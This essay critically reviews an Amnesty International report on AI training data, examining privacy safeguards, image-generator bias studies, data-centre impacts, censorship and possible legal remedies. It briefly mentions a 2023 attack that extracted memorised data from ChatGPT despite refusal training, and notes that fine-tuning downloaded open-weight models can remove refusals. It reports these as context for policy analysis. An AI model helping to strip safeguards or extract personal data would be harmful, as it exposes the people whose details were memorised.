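Even if every crawler obeyed, Nora Vell would have trouble keeping her page from AI developers. A line addressed to OpenAI's crawler doesn't apply to Common Crawl's, and OpenAI could still get her page from Common Crawl's archive. If she asked all crawlers to stay away, search engines would stop reading her page too, and parents looking for a piano teacher might not find her. To block only AI crawlers, she has to know their names, which some developers don't disclose. Her request also doesn't remove copies that crawlers have already made.

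The more basic limitation is that the website's owner controls robots.txt. If a local newspaper writes about Nora Vell's concert, the newspaper decides whether crawlers may read the article. A patient who posts in a health forum likewise depends on whoever runs the forum. So a developer that respects every robots.txt file is following the wishes of website owners, which may differ from those of the people whose information appears on their sites.

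### Leaving out whole websites

A developer can also choose which sites to exclude. OpenAI said that for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 it removed limited categories of websites, such as pornography and the dark web, along with duplicates and content that broke its policies. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports that OpenAI presented these steps as ways to reduce the processing of personal information. But a developer would also remove pornography and duplicates to get a better model, and OpenAI kept social media and forums, where people write most about themselves and each other.

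The exclusion that OpenAI described to Amnesty, which covers sources that aggregate personal data, sounds better targeted. These sources presumably include people-search sites, which compile addresses, telephone numbers and relatives' names. Excluding them has almost no effect on a chatbot's usefulness and protects people who don't know the sites exist. It also reduces repetition in the training data, which lowers the risk of memorisation.

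It would do less for Nora Vell. Her own website and the newspaper aren't aggregators, and a directory of music teachers might not count as one either. The EDPB recommends excluding sites that structurally contain certain kinds of data, but as one of several measures, together with filters that work within a page.

### Removing personal details from the text

Such filters search the text itself and delete or replace what they recognise. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI ran a third-party filter over users' ChatGPT conversations before training on a selection of them, and separated the conversations from users' accounts. But those conversations were not the data that mattered to Nora Vell, and the steps OpenAI listed for web pages include no comparable filter.

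So the people who had chosen to use ChatGPT got more protection than those who hadn't. This difference affected the outcome in Canada, where the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners accepted the collection of users' conversations as proportionate, partly because of the filter, but found the collection from the web too broad. Three of these regulators held that sensitive details could still get through the filter and that OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

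One week after its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI published a filter of its own. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a customisable model, released on 22 April, that finds and redacts details such as names and bank account numbers, including in text meant for AI training. The release makes it harder for any developer to claim that filtering is impractical, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI runs the filter on its own web data.

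The audits of open datasets show that automatic removal can miss personal data and can also delete material that isn't personal. The program meant to find faces in DataComp CommonPool missed many of them, and most strings in the Pile that looked like telephone numbers were something else. A filter that deleted all those strings would have damaged a lot of computer code and part numbers. A model that reads the surrounding text should make fewer such mistakes than a fixed search pattern, but would cost more per page.

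Names are the hardest case because a chatbot needs to know the names of public figures. The developer therefore has to decide who counts as a public figure, which isn't obvious for a local politician or a moderately successful pianist.

### Opt-outs and objections

ChatGPT users can turn off training on their conversations. Quebec's regulator found that training should have been off by default. The setting gives no control to people whose information someone else enters. If a parent pastes Nora Vell's number into ChatGPT and asks for help with a message to her, only the parent can decide whether OpenAI may train on that conversation.

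Non-users have to send OpenAI a request, so they must first suspect that it has their data. OpenAI then has to verify that the information relates directly and uniquely to them, for instance through an email address or telephone number. If it can, it adds the verified details to a blocklist, which keeps them out of ChatGPT's answers, and filters them out of future training runs. Otherwise, it will say only whether the name appears in its training datasets.

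Nora Vell has an unusual name and a published telephone number, so she would have a good chance of getting OpenAI to remove her information. If a stranger discussed the health of a teacher called Anna Smith in a forum, she probably wouldn't, because nothing in the post shows which Anna Smith it is about. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious, because otherwise one Anna Smith could erase facts about another. But the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the company wasn't doing enough, given how much information it had collected.

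Deleting the original page is no substitute for a request. OpenAI had no fixed retention period for data from public websites and kept the data for as long as it needed them to train further models. If Nora Vell took down her website today, OpenAI could still train its next model on an old copy.

Requests to correct false statements go through the same verification. If OpenAI can't fix the error for technical reasons, it blocks the information. The regulators also found that OpenAI had evaluated its models' accuracy on subjects such as mathematics and history, but not the general accuracy of their statements about people. OpenAI therefore couldn't say how many people might have something to correct.

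### Refusals

After pre-training, human trainers and further training steer a model towards refusing some requests. For example, it may answer "I can't help with that" when someone asks for a private person's address. Such refusals can protect people without their having to do anything, even if they have never heard of ChatGPT.

Refusal training changes how the model responds but leaves most of what it has memorised in place. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT exploited this weakness, but it was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show that refusals fail when an ordinary user pries into a neighbour's life.

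The other problem is that, as the Canadian regulators found, OpenAI's categories of sensitive or private information were narrower than the legal definition of personal information, which also covers opinions and rumours. A model might therefore withhold Nora Vell's home address but still repeat a forum user's claim that she is rude to her pupils.

Whether a model refuses a request also depends on who runs it. Anyone can download versions of LLaMA, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion and train them further, which can remove the refusals. A blocklist on a company's website has no effect on these downloaded copies.

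### Removing data from a trained model

OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that it can't currently make a model unlearn particular personal information, because training repeatedly adjusts billions of parameters. If someone asks for their information to be removed, the company could train a new model without the page that contains it, but it won't do that for every request. The information may therefore stay in the existing model until OpenAI retires it.

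This part of the defence is convincing. OpenAI also said that its models don't store copies of the information they learned from. That is misleading, because they can memorise passages, as the Munich court found with song lyrics. OpenAI's use of a blocklist to withhold personal details also suggests that its models can output them.

OpenAI's "deletion" therefore means suppressing a person's information in the current product and excluding it from later ones, which is less than the word suggests. That may still be enough for most people in practice, as long as the blocklist works and OpenAI keeps it.

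The safeguards differ most in who has to act:

| Safeguard | Who has to act | Does it protect someone who never used the product? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | site owner and crawler operator | only on sites whose owners use it |
| Excluding websites | developer | yes, for what those sites contain |
| Removing personal details before training | developer | yes, if the developer filters web pages as well as chats |
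| Turning off training on chats | user | no |
| Objection or deletion request | the person concerned | yes, if they know to ask and OpenAI can verify the data |
| Refusals | developer | yes, against ordinary questions |
| Unlearning | developer | not currently available, according to OpenAI |

### How others received the report

Press coverage mostly repeated Amnesty's findings. Digital Watch's *Amnesty International warns that AI models are built on privacy violations* listed the companies that had replied but not what they said. It credited the report with moving the argument beyond copyright and competition, and said Amnesty's recommendations would "significantly raise the stakes" for developers. JURIST's article didn't include any comment from the companies either, so neither article mentioned OpenAI's claim that it excludes some personal data.

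Campaigners were enthusiastic about the report. The Good Lobby called it a useful tool because it presents AI development as a series of deliberate choices that governments can regulate. The Good Lobby also repeated and exaggerated one of the report's errors, implying that OpenAI had used all of Common Crawl for GPT-3.

The Freelance, the newsletter of a journalists' union branch in London, also welcomed the report. Its article *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights* recommended all 44 pages and said that Amnesty's first two demands to states, the ban and the transparency law, "align very closely with our interests". The transparency law would help writers find out who had used their work. The ban is less certain to help them, because it concerns personal data. A developer that removed people's details from a newspaper article and trained on the rest might satisfy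 Amnesty without paying the journalist anything.

Software developers asked the sharpest questions, in a thread about Amnesty International's report on the forum Lobsters. One worried that governments would end up banning all web scraping, including its many harmless uses. Another thought the call for a prohibition would make readers dismiss good points about consent and bias as "untenable idealism". A third replied that asking states to prohibit whatever violates human rights is the least one could expect of Amnesty, but conceded that this depends on whether the systems do violate them. The debate should focus on that question, where Amnesty's legal case is weakest.

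Another commenter asked why Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, wasn't among the companies Amnesty had contacted, and guessed that Amnesty might have lacked sources on it. Amnesty doesn't explain the omission and says only that it chose some of the most popular standalone tools. Claude fits its definition of a standalone tool, and the list includes less widely used products.

Amnesty International did not send Anthropic the questions about scraping that it put to Anthropic's competitors, but there is little sign of favouritism. The report discusses the US military's use of Claude, and on 5 May Amnesty wrote to both Anthropic and OpenAI about military uses. Anthropic had not replied when Amnesty published OpenAI's answer. The proposed ban would still apply to Claude, and to xAI's Grok, which Amnesty also left out, if they were built on unlawful scraping.

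## Are the report's other charges supported?

Amnesty International accuses generative AI not only of invading privacy but also of discrimination, environmental damage, censorship and manipulation. The evidence of discrimination is good, and much of the bias comes from training data. But that bias depends on how developers select and balance the data, so a company could reproduce it with licensed material. The other three charges have little to do with scraping. Data centres and automated moderation cause problems however a company gets its data. Amnesty has little direct evidence of manipulation.

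### Do image generators discriminate?

Amnesty's most concrete example is a study of DALL-E published in December 2024. Women make up 64% of Australia's pharmacists, but 69.7% of the pharmacists in DALL-E's pictures were men. Of all the pharmacists pictured, 93.5% had light skin and none had dark skin.

Other tests of DALL-E gave very different results. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* found that 86.5% of the hospital executives in DALL-E's images were men. *BAFIS* (2026), a test with English and German prompts, found that DALL-E 3 showed men and women equally often, while Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium showed men much more often. Results depend heavily on the occupation and the wording of the prompt, so no single percentage describes a generator's bias.

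In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether the problem fades as models improve. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and used software to classify each person's apparent gender. They also made a small comparison with OpenAI's GPT-image-1, using 100 images of the five most stereotyped occupations.

| Subject | Generator | Men |
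|---|---|---|
| Australian pharmacists | DALL-E | 69.7% |
| US hospital executives | DALL-E | 86.5% |
| | Midjourney | 69.5% |
| | Google's Imagen | 50.3% |
| 20 occupations | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% |
| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% |
| | Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% |
| | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% |
| Five most stereotyped occupations | the four Stable Diffusion versions | 84.5% |
| | GPT-image-1 | 68.5% |

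Compared with the American workforce, the four versions of Stable Diffusion underrepresented women by an average of 20 to 31 percentage points, and the bias got worse before it got better. Women are 48% of American scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the pictures. *BAFIS*, by contrast, found no such exaggeration when it compared the generators it tested with German employment statistics.

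The best evidence on current products concerns race. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8. The prompts named an occupation, a sex and a racial or national group, but never mentioned attractiveness. The researchers scored the resulting faces with two programs trained to predict how attractive people would find them. Every generator's white faces scored higher on average than its Black faces on both programs.

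The scoring programs could favour white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also ran them on photographs of real people. The gap was much smaller for the real faces, at 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations, than for the generated ones, at 0.61 and 0.74. The scoring programs therefore can't account for all of the gap in the generated faces.

It is unclear whether a picture of a male pharmacist violates human rights. The UN convention on discrimination against women, which Amnesty International quotes, covers distinctions that impair women's exercise of their rights. A stereotyped picture doesn't by itself deny anyone a job, and Amnesty doesn't show that it leads to such harm.

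Alvero and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence. They asked 570 Americans to rate job applicants. Participants who had first seen very attractive AI-generated faces rated the same real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy, and recommended fewer of them for interviews. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment shows that generated images can affect how people treat real applicants, but it tested the effect of attractive faces, not of racial or gender stereotypes.

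### Is scraping the cause?

Amnesty argues that the web is full of prejudice, that scraping copies it into the training data, and that larger datasets contain more of it. It writes that models and their outputs become more hateful and racist "as the size of the model (and training dataset) increases".

Its main source, *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), compares LAION-400M with the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. A hate-speech detector flagged 0.298% of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of 12.8 million captions from the larger dataset.

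The increase is statistically solid but small, at about one more flagged caption in every 2,200. The detector also makes mistakes. One caption it rated as probably aggressive was a joke begging readers to tell a man to burn his trousers.

In the second, more disturbing half of the study, Birhane and colleagues gave 597 standardised portraits to two CLIP models of identical design and size, one trained on each dataset. For each portrait, the model had to choose one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

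| Result | Trained on 400 million pairs | Trained on 2.3 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Black men labelled "criminal" | 14.0% | 77.4% |
| Black women labelled "criminal" | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| All portraits labelled "human being" | 18.6% | 9.4% |

Amnesty reads too much into these results. CLIP matches pictures with text and doesn't generate images, so the study isn't direct evidence about generated outputs. It also doesn't show that bias grows with model size, because the researchers deliberately kept that constant. Amnesty would have found some support for this claim in a 2024 follow-up, in which more data made the "criminal" label more common in larger models. But more data made the label less common in smaller models, so larger datasets don't always make models more racist.

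Besides making the dataset larger, LAION loosened its filter, accepting captions that matched their pictures less well. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible reason for the extra hateful captions. If they are right, LAION could have avoided some of the damage by keeping the stricter filter.

Newer research supports Amnesty's basic point that bias passes from the data to the model. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the apparent gender and race of nearly 200 million people in the dataset's pictures. Men, and people who looked Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related text more often than expected. How often men and women appeared with particular words predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the dataset. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates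 with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of dataset predicted bias better than any other feature of how developers built them.

But larger datasets don't always make bias worse. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) studied 194 models of this type. One test was to recognise blond hair, which models tend to do worst for blond men because they associate blond hair with women. Models trained on more data generally did better for the group they handled worst, with a correlation of 0.57. This bias is milder than calling someone a criminal, but the finding goes against the trend Amnesty describes.

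Careful selection of training data also helped. On a test of recognising cars in misleading surroundings, models trained on a curated dataset scored 78.7% on their worst group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. The test involves no people, so it is only indirect evidence about discrimination. Both datasets came from web crawls, so the difference can't be due to scraping.

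Lawful data could also produce a biased model. Suppose Nora Vell, the invented piano teacher, and thousands of her colleagues sold their portraits to an AI company. If nearly all of them were white women, the company's generator would learn to depict piano teachers as white women, without any scraped data. A model could learn many other stereotypes from a licensed archive of old newspapers or stock photographs.

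I think scraping contributes indirectly, by making it cheap to collect far more material than anyone can check. A company that pays for each picture has more reason to look at what it is buying. Automatic filters don't fully make up for the lack of checking. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane and Prabhu, 2023) found that hateful captions remained in LAION's datasets even after strict image-based filtering.

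Amnesty also counts fake sexual images of real people as discrimination, because the victims are mostly women and girls. The harm is serious. The American clearing house for reports of child abuse material recorded a 1,325% increase in reports involving AI in 2024, though these are still a small share of the total. Scraping has some connection to the problem, since LAION-5B contained links to abuse images. But in the cases Amnesty describes, from schools and towns in the United States and Spain, someone made fake nude pictures of a girl they knew. A model trained on licensed adult photographs could be misused in the same way.

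### Energy and water

Amnesty International argues that scraping harms the environment because it supplies enormous datasets, which lead to larger models that need more chips, electricity and cooling water.

The first part of this argument is correct. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Doubling both numbers quadruples the computation. But the calculation would be the same if OpenAI had bought every token from a publisher. It also leaves out the electricity a chatbot consumes each time someone uses it, which does not depend on where the training data came from.

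If a ban on scraping left developers with much less data, they might train smaller models and use less energy. They might also replace the missing text with synthetic data, which takes extra computation to generate. Amnesty doesn't consider either possibility.

The report's main emissions figures are a 48% rise in Google's greenhouse gas emissions since 2019 and a 29% rise in Microsoft's since 2020. Both were old when Amnesty published them in May 2026. The first comes from Google's 2024 environmental report. Amnesty dates the second to "between 2020 and 2024", but cites a July 2024 news article, so the figure can't cover all of that year. In their 2025 reports, Google reported an increase of 51% and Microsoft about 23%.

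These figures cover whole companies, including their suppliers, so they don't measure the effect of AI alone. The companies' data centres also run search, email, video and ordinary business software. Amnesty attributes Microsoft's increase to data centres that support AI, but gives no breakdown. AI is surely a growing part of the demand, but its share can't be calculated from company totals. Emissions are also an imperfect measure of energy use, because a company can use more electricity while buying more of it from clean sources.

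Amnesty's local examples are more persuasive. Residents have opposed a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a part of Santiago in Chile that has had severe droughts for years, and Amazon's data centres in Querétaro, a dry region of Mexico. In such places, a single large data centre can matter even if it makes little difference to global emissions.

Microsoft told Amnesty that it was investing in carbon-free energy and would be "water positive" by 2030, returning more water than it uses. It said it intended to keep the electricity costs of its data centres off household bills. Amazon has the same water target. It said the buildings it had chosen for Querétaro are air-cooled and won't need a continuing supply of cooling water.

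Amazon's answer on water is good, if accurate. But the newspaper article Amnesty cites on Querétaro is about blackouts as well as drought, and Amazon said little about energy. Its company-wide water targets are less reassuring, because water restored in one region doesn't help people in another. Amazon acknowledged that mining cobalt and copper for AI hardware carries human rights risks. It said it had assessed its cloud business in 2025 and drawn up plans, which Amnesty says Amazon has not published.

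Amnesty's demand for environmental assessments and public reporting would address these problems directly. A ban on unlawful scraping would address them only by accident.

### Moderation in neglected languages

Scraped text is mostly English, so language models tend to work less well in other languages. Amnesty argues that social media companies that use such models to moderate posts will wrongly remove lawful posts by people who write in other languages, especially people from marginalised groups.

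The companies are moving in this direction. Meta said in February 2024 that it had begun training language models on its community standards. TikTok told a British parliamentary committee in November 2025 that better AI had allowed it to reduce its safety staff, including people who trained moderators.

Amnesty has much less evidence of the resulting errors. It cites a 2019 report by the think tank New America, published three years before ChatGPT, for its claim that language models will suppress posts in these languages. Its best-known example is from October 2023, when Instagram's automatic translation inserted the word "terrorist" into the profiles of some Palestinian users. The mistake was appalling, but it was a mistranslation, not a moderation decision, and Amnesty doesn't establish that a large language model made it. The risk is plausible, but Amnesty doesn't show how large it is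 or compare how often these systems wrongly remove posts in English and in, say, Amharic or Burmese.

The connection with scraping is awkward for Amnesty because developers have too little text in these languages, and more scraping might help. For a language with few publishers and digital archives, public web pages may be the main source of text, so a developer restricted to licensed material could end up with a model even more dominated by English. Amnesty's request that companies invest in local languages is sensible, but it may conflict with the proposed ban unless someone pays for new data.

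The ban wouldn't reach most moderation systems anyway. It covers only standalone products, whereas Meta's moderation software runs inside Facebook and Instagram.

Amnesty also supports its criticism of automated moderation with a $375 million verdict against Meta. It says a Los Angeles jury delivered the verdict on 25 March 2026, but the Guardian article it cites is dated 24 March and concerns a New Mexico jury. Witnesses reportedly said Meta's reliance on AI moderation had produced so many useless reports that investigators couldn't pursue crimes against children. This testimony is relevant to the quality of moderation, but it concerns a different failure from censoring lawful speech and has no apparent connection with scraped training data.

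### DeepSeek's refusals

Amnesty cites DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and a 2025 study by Can Rager and others, who developed a way to identify which topics a model avoids. Their list for R1 included Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong, the camps in Xinjiang, and criticism of China's political system and leaders. It also included New Zealand, which suggests that some entries are errors.

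Amnesty has good evidence of DeepSeek's political refusals, and it correctly attributes them to "censorship tuning". OpenAI uses the same kind of training to make ChatGPT withhold private addresses, and DeepSeek could add the same refusals to a model trained entirely on licensed books.

This charge therefore doesn't belong in an argument about the data pipeline. It is still a serious concern for freedom of expression, particularly because Chinese authorities have adopted the model for public services and the courts. The remedy would have to address political control over a model's answers, which a ban on scraping would not do.

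### Do chatbots manipulate people?

Amnesty's last charge is that generative AI threatens freedom of thought. The report argues that people trust large models too much because they assume more data means more accurate answers. It says that repeated exposure to biased answers and predictive suggestions then shapes their beliefs without their noticing.

Most of the report's sources give good reasons to worry but don't directly test how far chatbots change people's political views. Virginia Eubanks's 2018 book describes American child protection workers who deferred to a risk-scoring tool much simpler than a chatbot. A 2023 article in *Science* by Celeste Kidd and Abeba Birhane applies general findings about repetition and belief to AI. A 2025 survey asked office workers how much mental effort they thought they were making.

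A 2024 article by Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn comes closer to the charge. It suggests that software that proposes the next words while people are writing may interrupt their thinking and change their views. But Amnesty doesn't report how often this happens or how large the change is.

Amnesty International's section on scraping also discusses a study by the Dutch data protection authority, which found that ChatGPT and other chatbots giving voting advice underrepresented centrist parties and directed users towards far-right or green-labour ones. That is worrying, but Amnesty doesn't say whether the advice changed anyone's vote or whether scraped training data caused the distortion.

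Conversations with AI can shift people's political views, so the risk is real. But Amnesty is mainly worried about influence that users don't notice, and it gives no measurement of that influence. Even a small effect could matter in a close election if millions of people used the same chatbot.

Amnesty's legal claim that predictive suggestions "may constitute coercion" also uses the word too broadly. International law treats freedom of thought as absolute, which means that no government interest can justify interfering with it. The definition of an interference therefore has to be narrow, or every advertisement and election leaflet would be a violation. Deliberate, covert manipulation by a company or government would fit a narrow definition much better.

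Scraping contributes only indirectly to covert persuasion by AI models. Large datasets help make models fluent and knowledgeable, which probably makes them more persuasive. But an equally capable model trained on licensed text could be just as persuasive, and whether it is used covertly depends on its developer's instructions.

### If all the training data were lawful

Suppose that the six companies replaced their datasets tomorrow with equally large ones for which they had permission from everyone concerned. The privacy complaint about collection would largely disappear, but most of the other problems would remain:

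| Problem | Would it remain? | What would address it more directly |
|---|---|---|
| Biased images and text | mostly, unless the new data were better balanced | selecting data carefully and testing each product |
| Fake sexual images | yes, if the model could still produce them | blocking such images and punishing those who make them |
| Energy and water use | yes | assessments and limits for each data centre |
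| Errors in moderation | yes, and perhaps more of them in small languages | local-language data and human moderators |
| DeepSeek's political refusals | yes | rules on political censorship of models |
| Manipulation | yes, to the extent that it happens | rules against covert persuasion |

Better data would make a large difference to only one of the four charges, discrimination, and permission alone doesn't make data better. Discrimination is also the only charge that could support a ban by itself, because Amnesty calls in its conclusion for prohibiting products with "demonstrated patterns of discrimination" however their makers got the data. But Amnesty doesn't say how much discrimination would justify a ban. If the gap that Alvero and colleagues measured were enough, states would have to prohibit all 27 image generators in the study.

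## What would a prohibition cover, and can AI be built without scraping personal data?

Amnesty International's ban would cover a chatbot app but not the same model inside a word processor. Regulators would struggle to prove how a company had built either product. Amnesty is right that developers can build AI with less personal data, because a few have done so with openly licensed or filtered text. But these models still learn from some personal data and are mostly weaker than the best models of similar size.

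### Four products under the ban

Suppose a country adopts the ban and finds that Omnia, the invented company that keeps everything its crawler collects, trained a language model on unlawfully scraped data.

Omnia's chatbot app is the easy case, because it is plainly a standalone system and the country has to prohibit it.

Omnia also sells a word processor with an optional writing assistant that runs on the same model. Amnesty International explicitly excludes such software from its definition, so Omnia could keep selling it and could probably expand the assistant to do most of what the chatbot did. The distinction doesn't help Nora Vell, the invented piano teacher, because Omnia copied her page once and used it for both products. Amnesty's definition is reasonable for choosing which products to study, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

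The third product is an open-weight version of the model, whose parameters Omnia has published for anyone to download. A file of parameters has no interface, so it arguably isn't a standalone system until someone adds one. But Amnesty's list includes LLaMA, which Meta releases in this form. The country could order websites to stop hosting the file, but it couldn't retrieve the copies people already have. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that nobody can take a published model away from users who have the computing power to run it themselves.

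Finally, a rival company that has never scraped a page trains a new model on the answers of Omnia's chatbot, a technique called distillation. If the ban doesn't cover the rival's model, Omnia could use the same technique, generating a training set with its banned model, training a replacement on it, and deleting the original. The replacement would probably contain much less personal data, since few of the answers would mention people like Nora Vell, but Omnia would keep most of the benefit of its scraping.

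If the ban does cover such models, regulators will have to trace which models learned from which. Software licensing offers a precedent for the broad reading. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a licence that treats a model trained substantially on another model's output as a derivative of it. The report also shows how hard the tracing is. Agaram's developers barred the most advanced commercial models from writing the replies their model learned from, but their own audit found two places where text from those models had got in.

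### Who would have to prove it?

Amnesty doesn't say what evidence would show that a company built a system on unlawful scraping.

If the regulator has to prove a violation, developers can protect themselves by keeping their datasets secret. Zingg and colleagues note that anyone can search a published dataset for personal data, whereas it is much harder to prove what a company used if its dataset is secret. They add that legal uncertainty has already led developers to publish less training data. A ban enforced this way would affect the most open developers first.

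Amnesty leans towards the opposite rule in its privacy chapter, where it counts a company's secrecy against the company. Companies are also expected to demonstrate compliance under the GDPR. This rule is fairer, but compliance is technically difficult to prove. Omnia could publish a clean dataset and falsely claim to have trained its model on it. An outsider couldn't easily check the claim by repeating the training, because the same data and code don't produce exactly the same parameters twice, and very few organisations could afford to try. Zingg and colleagues report that one method of verifying training has worked for models with about a billion parameters, but isn't yet efficient enough for the leading models.

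A regulator would therefore need access to Omnia's servers, records and staff. The Canadian investigation of OpenAI shows that regulators can get some of this access, but it took three years.

### Stopping, deleting and banning under existing law

Authorities already have several powers that resemble parts of Amnesty's proposal. The quickest is an order to stop processing personal data, which Italy used against ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. Such an order has no "standalone" limit, and a regulator can lift it when the company improves its practices.

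An order to delete a model is closer to what Amnesty wants. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used this remedy since 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from data that consumers hadn't properly agreed to share, according to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel. Several other cases followed:

| Company | Data at issue | What the company had to delete |
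|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | users' photos | facial recognition models |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | children's data | the data and any models built with them |
| Edmodo, 2023 | schoolchildren's data | models built with the data |
| Amazon's Ring, 2023 | videos from home security cameras | data products, including algorithms |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | images of shoppers | the images and algorithms built with them |

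The Everalbum order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the unlawfully collected data. Applied to Omnia, that wording would cover the model in the word processor as well as the one in the chatbot. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to comply and confirmed the deletion in January 2022. In the Kurbo case, the companies also paid $1.5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggested that model deletion might become a standard penalty even where the algorithms weren't the main issue. The study *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* confirms that the remedy has since spread beyond unlawfully collected data.

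A recent case shows that a company can delete models many years after obtaining the data they were trained on. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave about three million users' photos to the facial recognition company Clarifai without the users' knowledge, breaching its own privacy policy. The FTC settled with OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group in March 2026. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified on 7 April that it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, although the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing. The order against OkCupid carried no fine and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FTC’s OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, mainly forbids the companies to mislead people about how they use personal data.

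These cases support the principle that a company shouldn't keep a model it built with data it had no right to use. But they would be hard to extend to web scraping, because the data in them came from the companies' own users and customers rather than from public pages. An FTC official quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) said the agency "enforces the privacy promises that companies make", but OpenAI never made any promises to Nora Vell.

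The EU's AI Act contains the existing rule closest to Amnesty's proposed ban. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Like Amnesty's proposal, this bans a product because of how its maker gets the data. But it covers only facial recognition databases, so an image generator trained on the same photographs remains legal.

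The Act also lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. However, the Act's main requirement on training data is that providers publish a summary of it, and the GDPR determines whether collecting personal data is lawful. Under these provisions, a company could therefore lose access to the EU market for hiding its sources, but not for scraping telephone numbers if it disclosed doing so.

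No government appears to have adopted the ban Amnesty calls for, though it is harder to tell whether any is considering it. The EU's national governments are moving in the opposite direction, with a proposal to confirm in the GDPR that AI developers can rely on legitimate interests.

### Are small language models the answer?

Amnesty says that many kinds of generative AI don't rely on unlawful scraping, and gives small language models as its example. It describes them as cheaper to run, more accurate and often trained on local or industry-specific data. One of its two sources, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), makes a good case for small models, but for different reasons.

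Belcak and colleagues define a small model as one that runs fast enough for a single user on an ordinary consumer device. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They argue that such models suit AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, because many of the steps are narrow and repetitive. They estimate that running a model with seven billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Their argument is about cost and suitability, not privacy. They recommend combining small models with large ones for tasks that need open-ended conversation, which is what the chatbots on Amnesty's list are for.

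Several of the small models they praise also depend on scraping. DeepSeek, one of the six companies Amnesty accuses, trained its DeepSeek-R1-Distill models on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Salesforce made xLAM-2-8B by further training Meta's Llama. Microsoft trained Phi-2 on filtered web pages and on text written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Hugging Face trained SmolLM2 largely on filtered versions of Common Crawl.

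A model with few parameters can also learn from an enormous amount of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B, which is small by Belcak and colleagues' definition, on 36 trillion tokens. That is 120 times as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on, though GPT-3 has more than 20 times as many parameters.

Small models have some privacy advantages. They memorise less than large ones, and people can run them on their own devices without sending their conversations to a company, although running a model locally protects the person using it rather than Nora Vell.

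### Building a model from openly licensed text

The Common Pile is better evidence for Amnesty's claim. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text that was out of copyright or licensed for anyone to reuse. The 30 sources include research papers, computer code, patents, court decisions, old books, Wikipedia and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. Filtering and removing duplicates left about 1.8 terabytes, or roughly 460 billion tokens.

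They used this text to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters, and compared them with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The average below covers 11 tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday situation. HumanEval tests programming.

| Model | Training tokens | Average | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
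|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Meta's first LLaMA | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 74.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

Comma slightly outperformed Meta's models from 2023 on average, which is impressive for a model trained without ordinary web text. It is weaker on everyday knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that traces scores on the HellaSwag benchmark to material such as personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports, of which the Common Pile has little. Much of this material is on small websites like Nora Vell's, so leaving them out does weaken a model's everyday knowledge.

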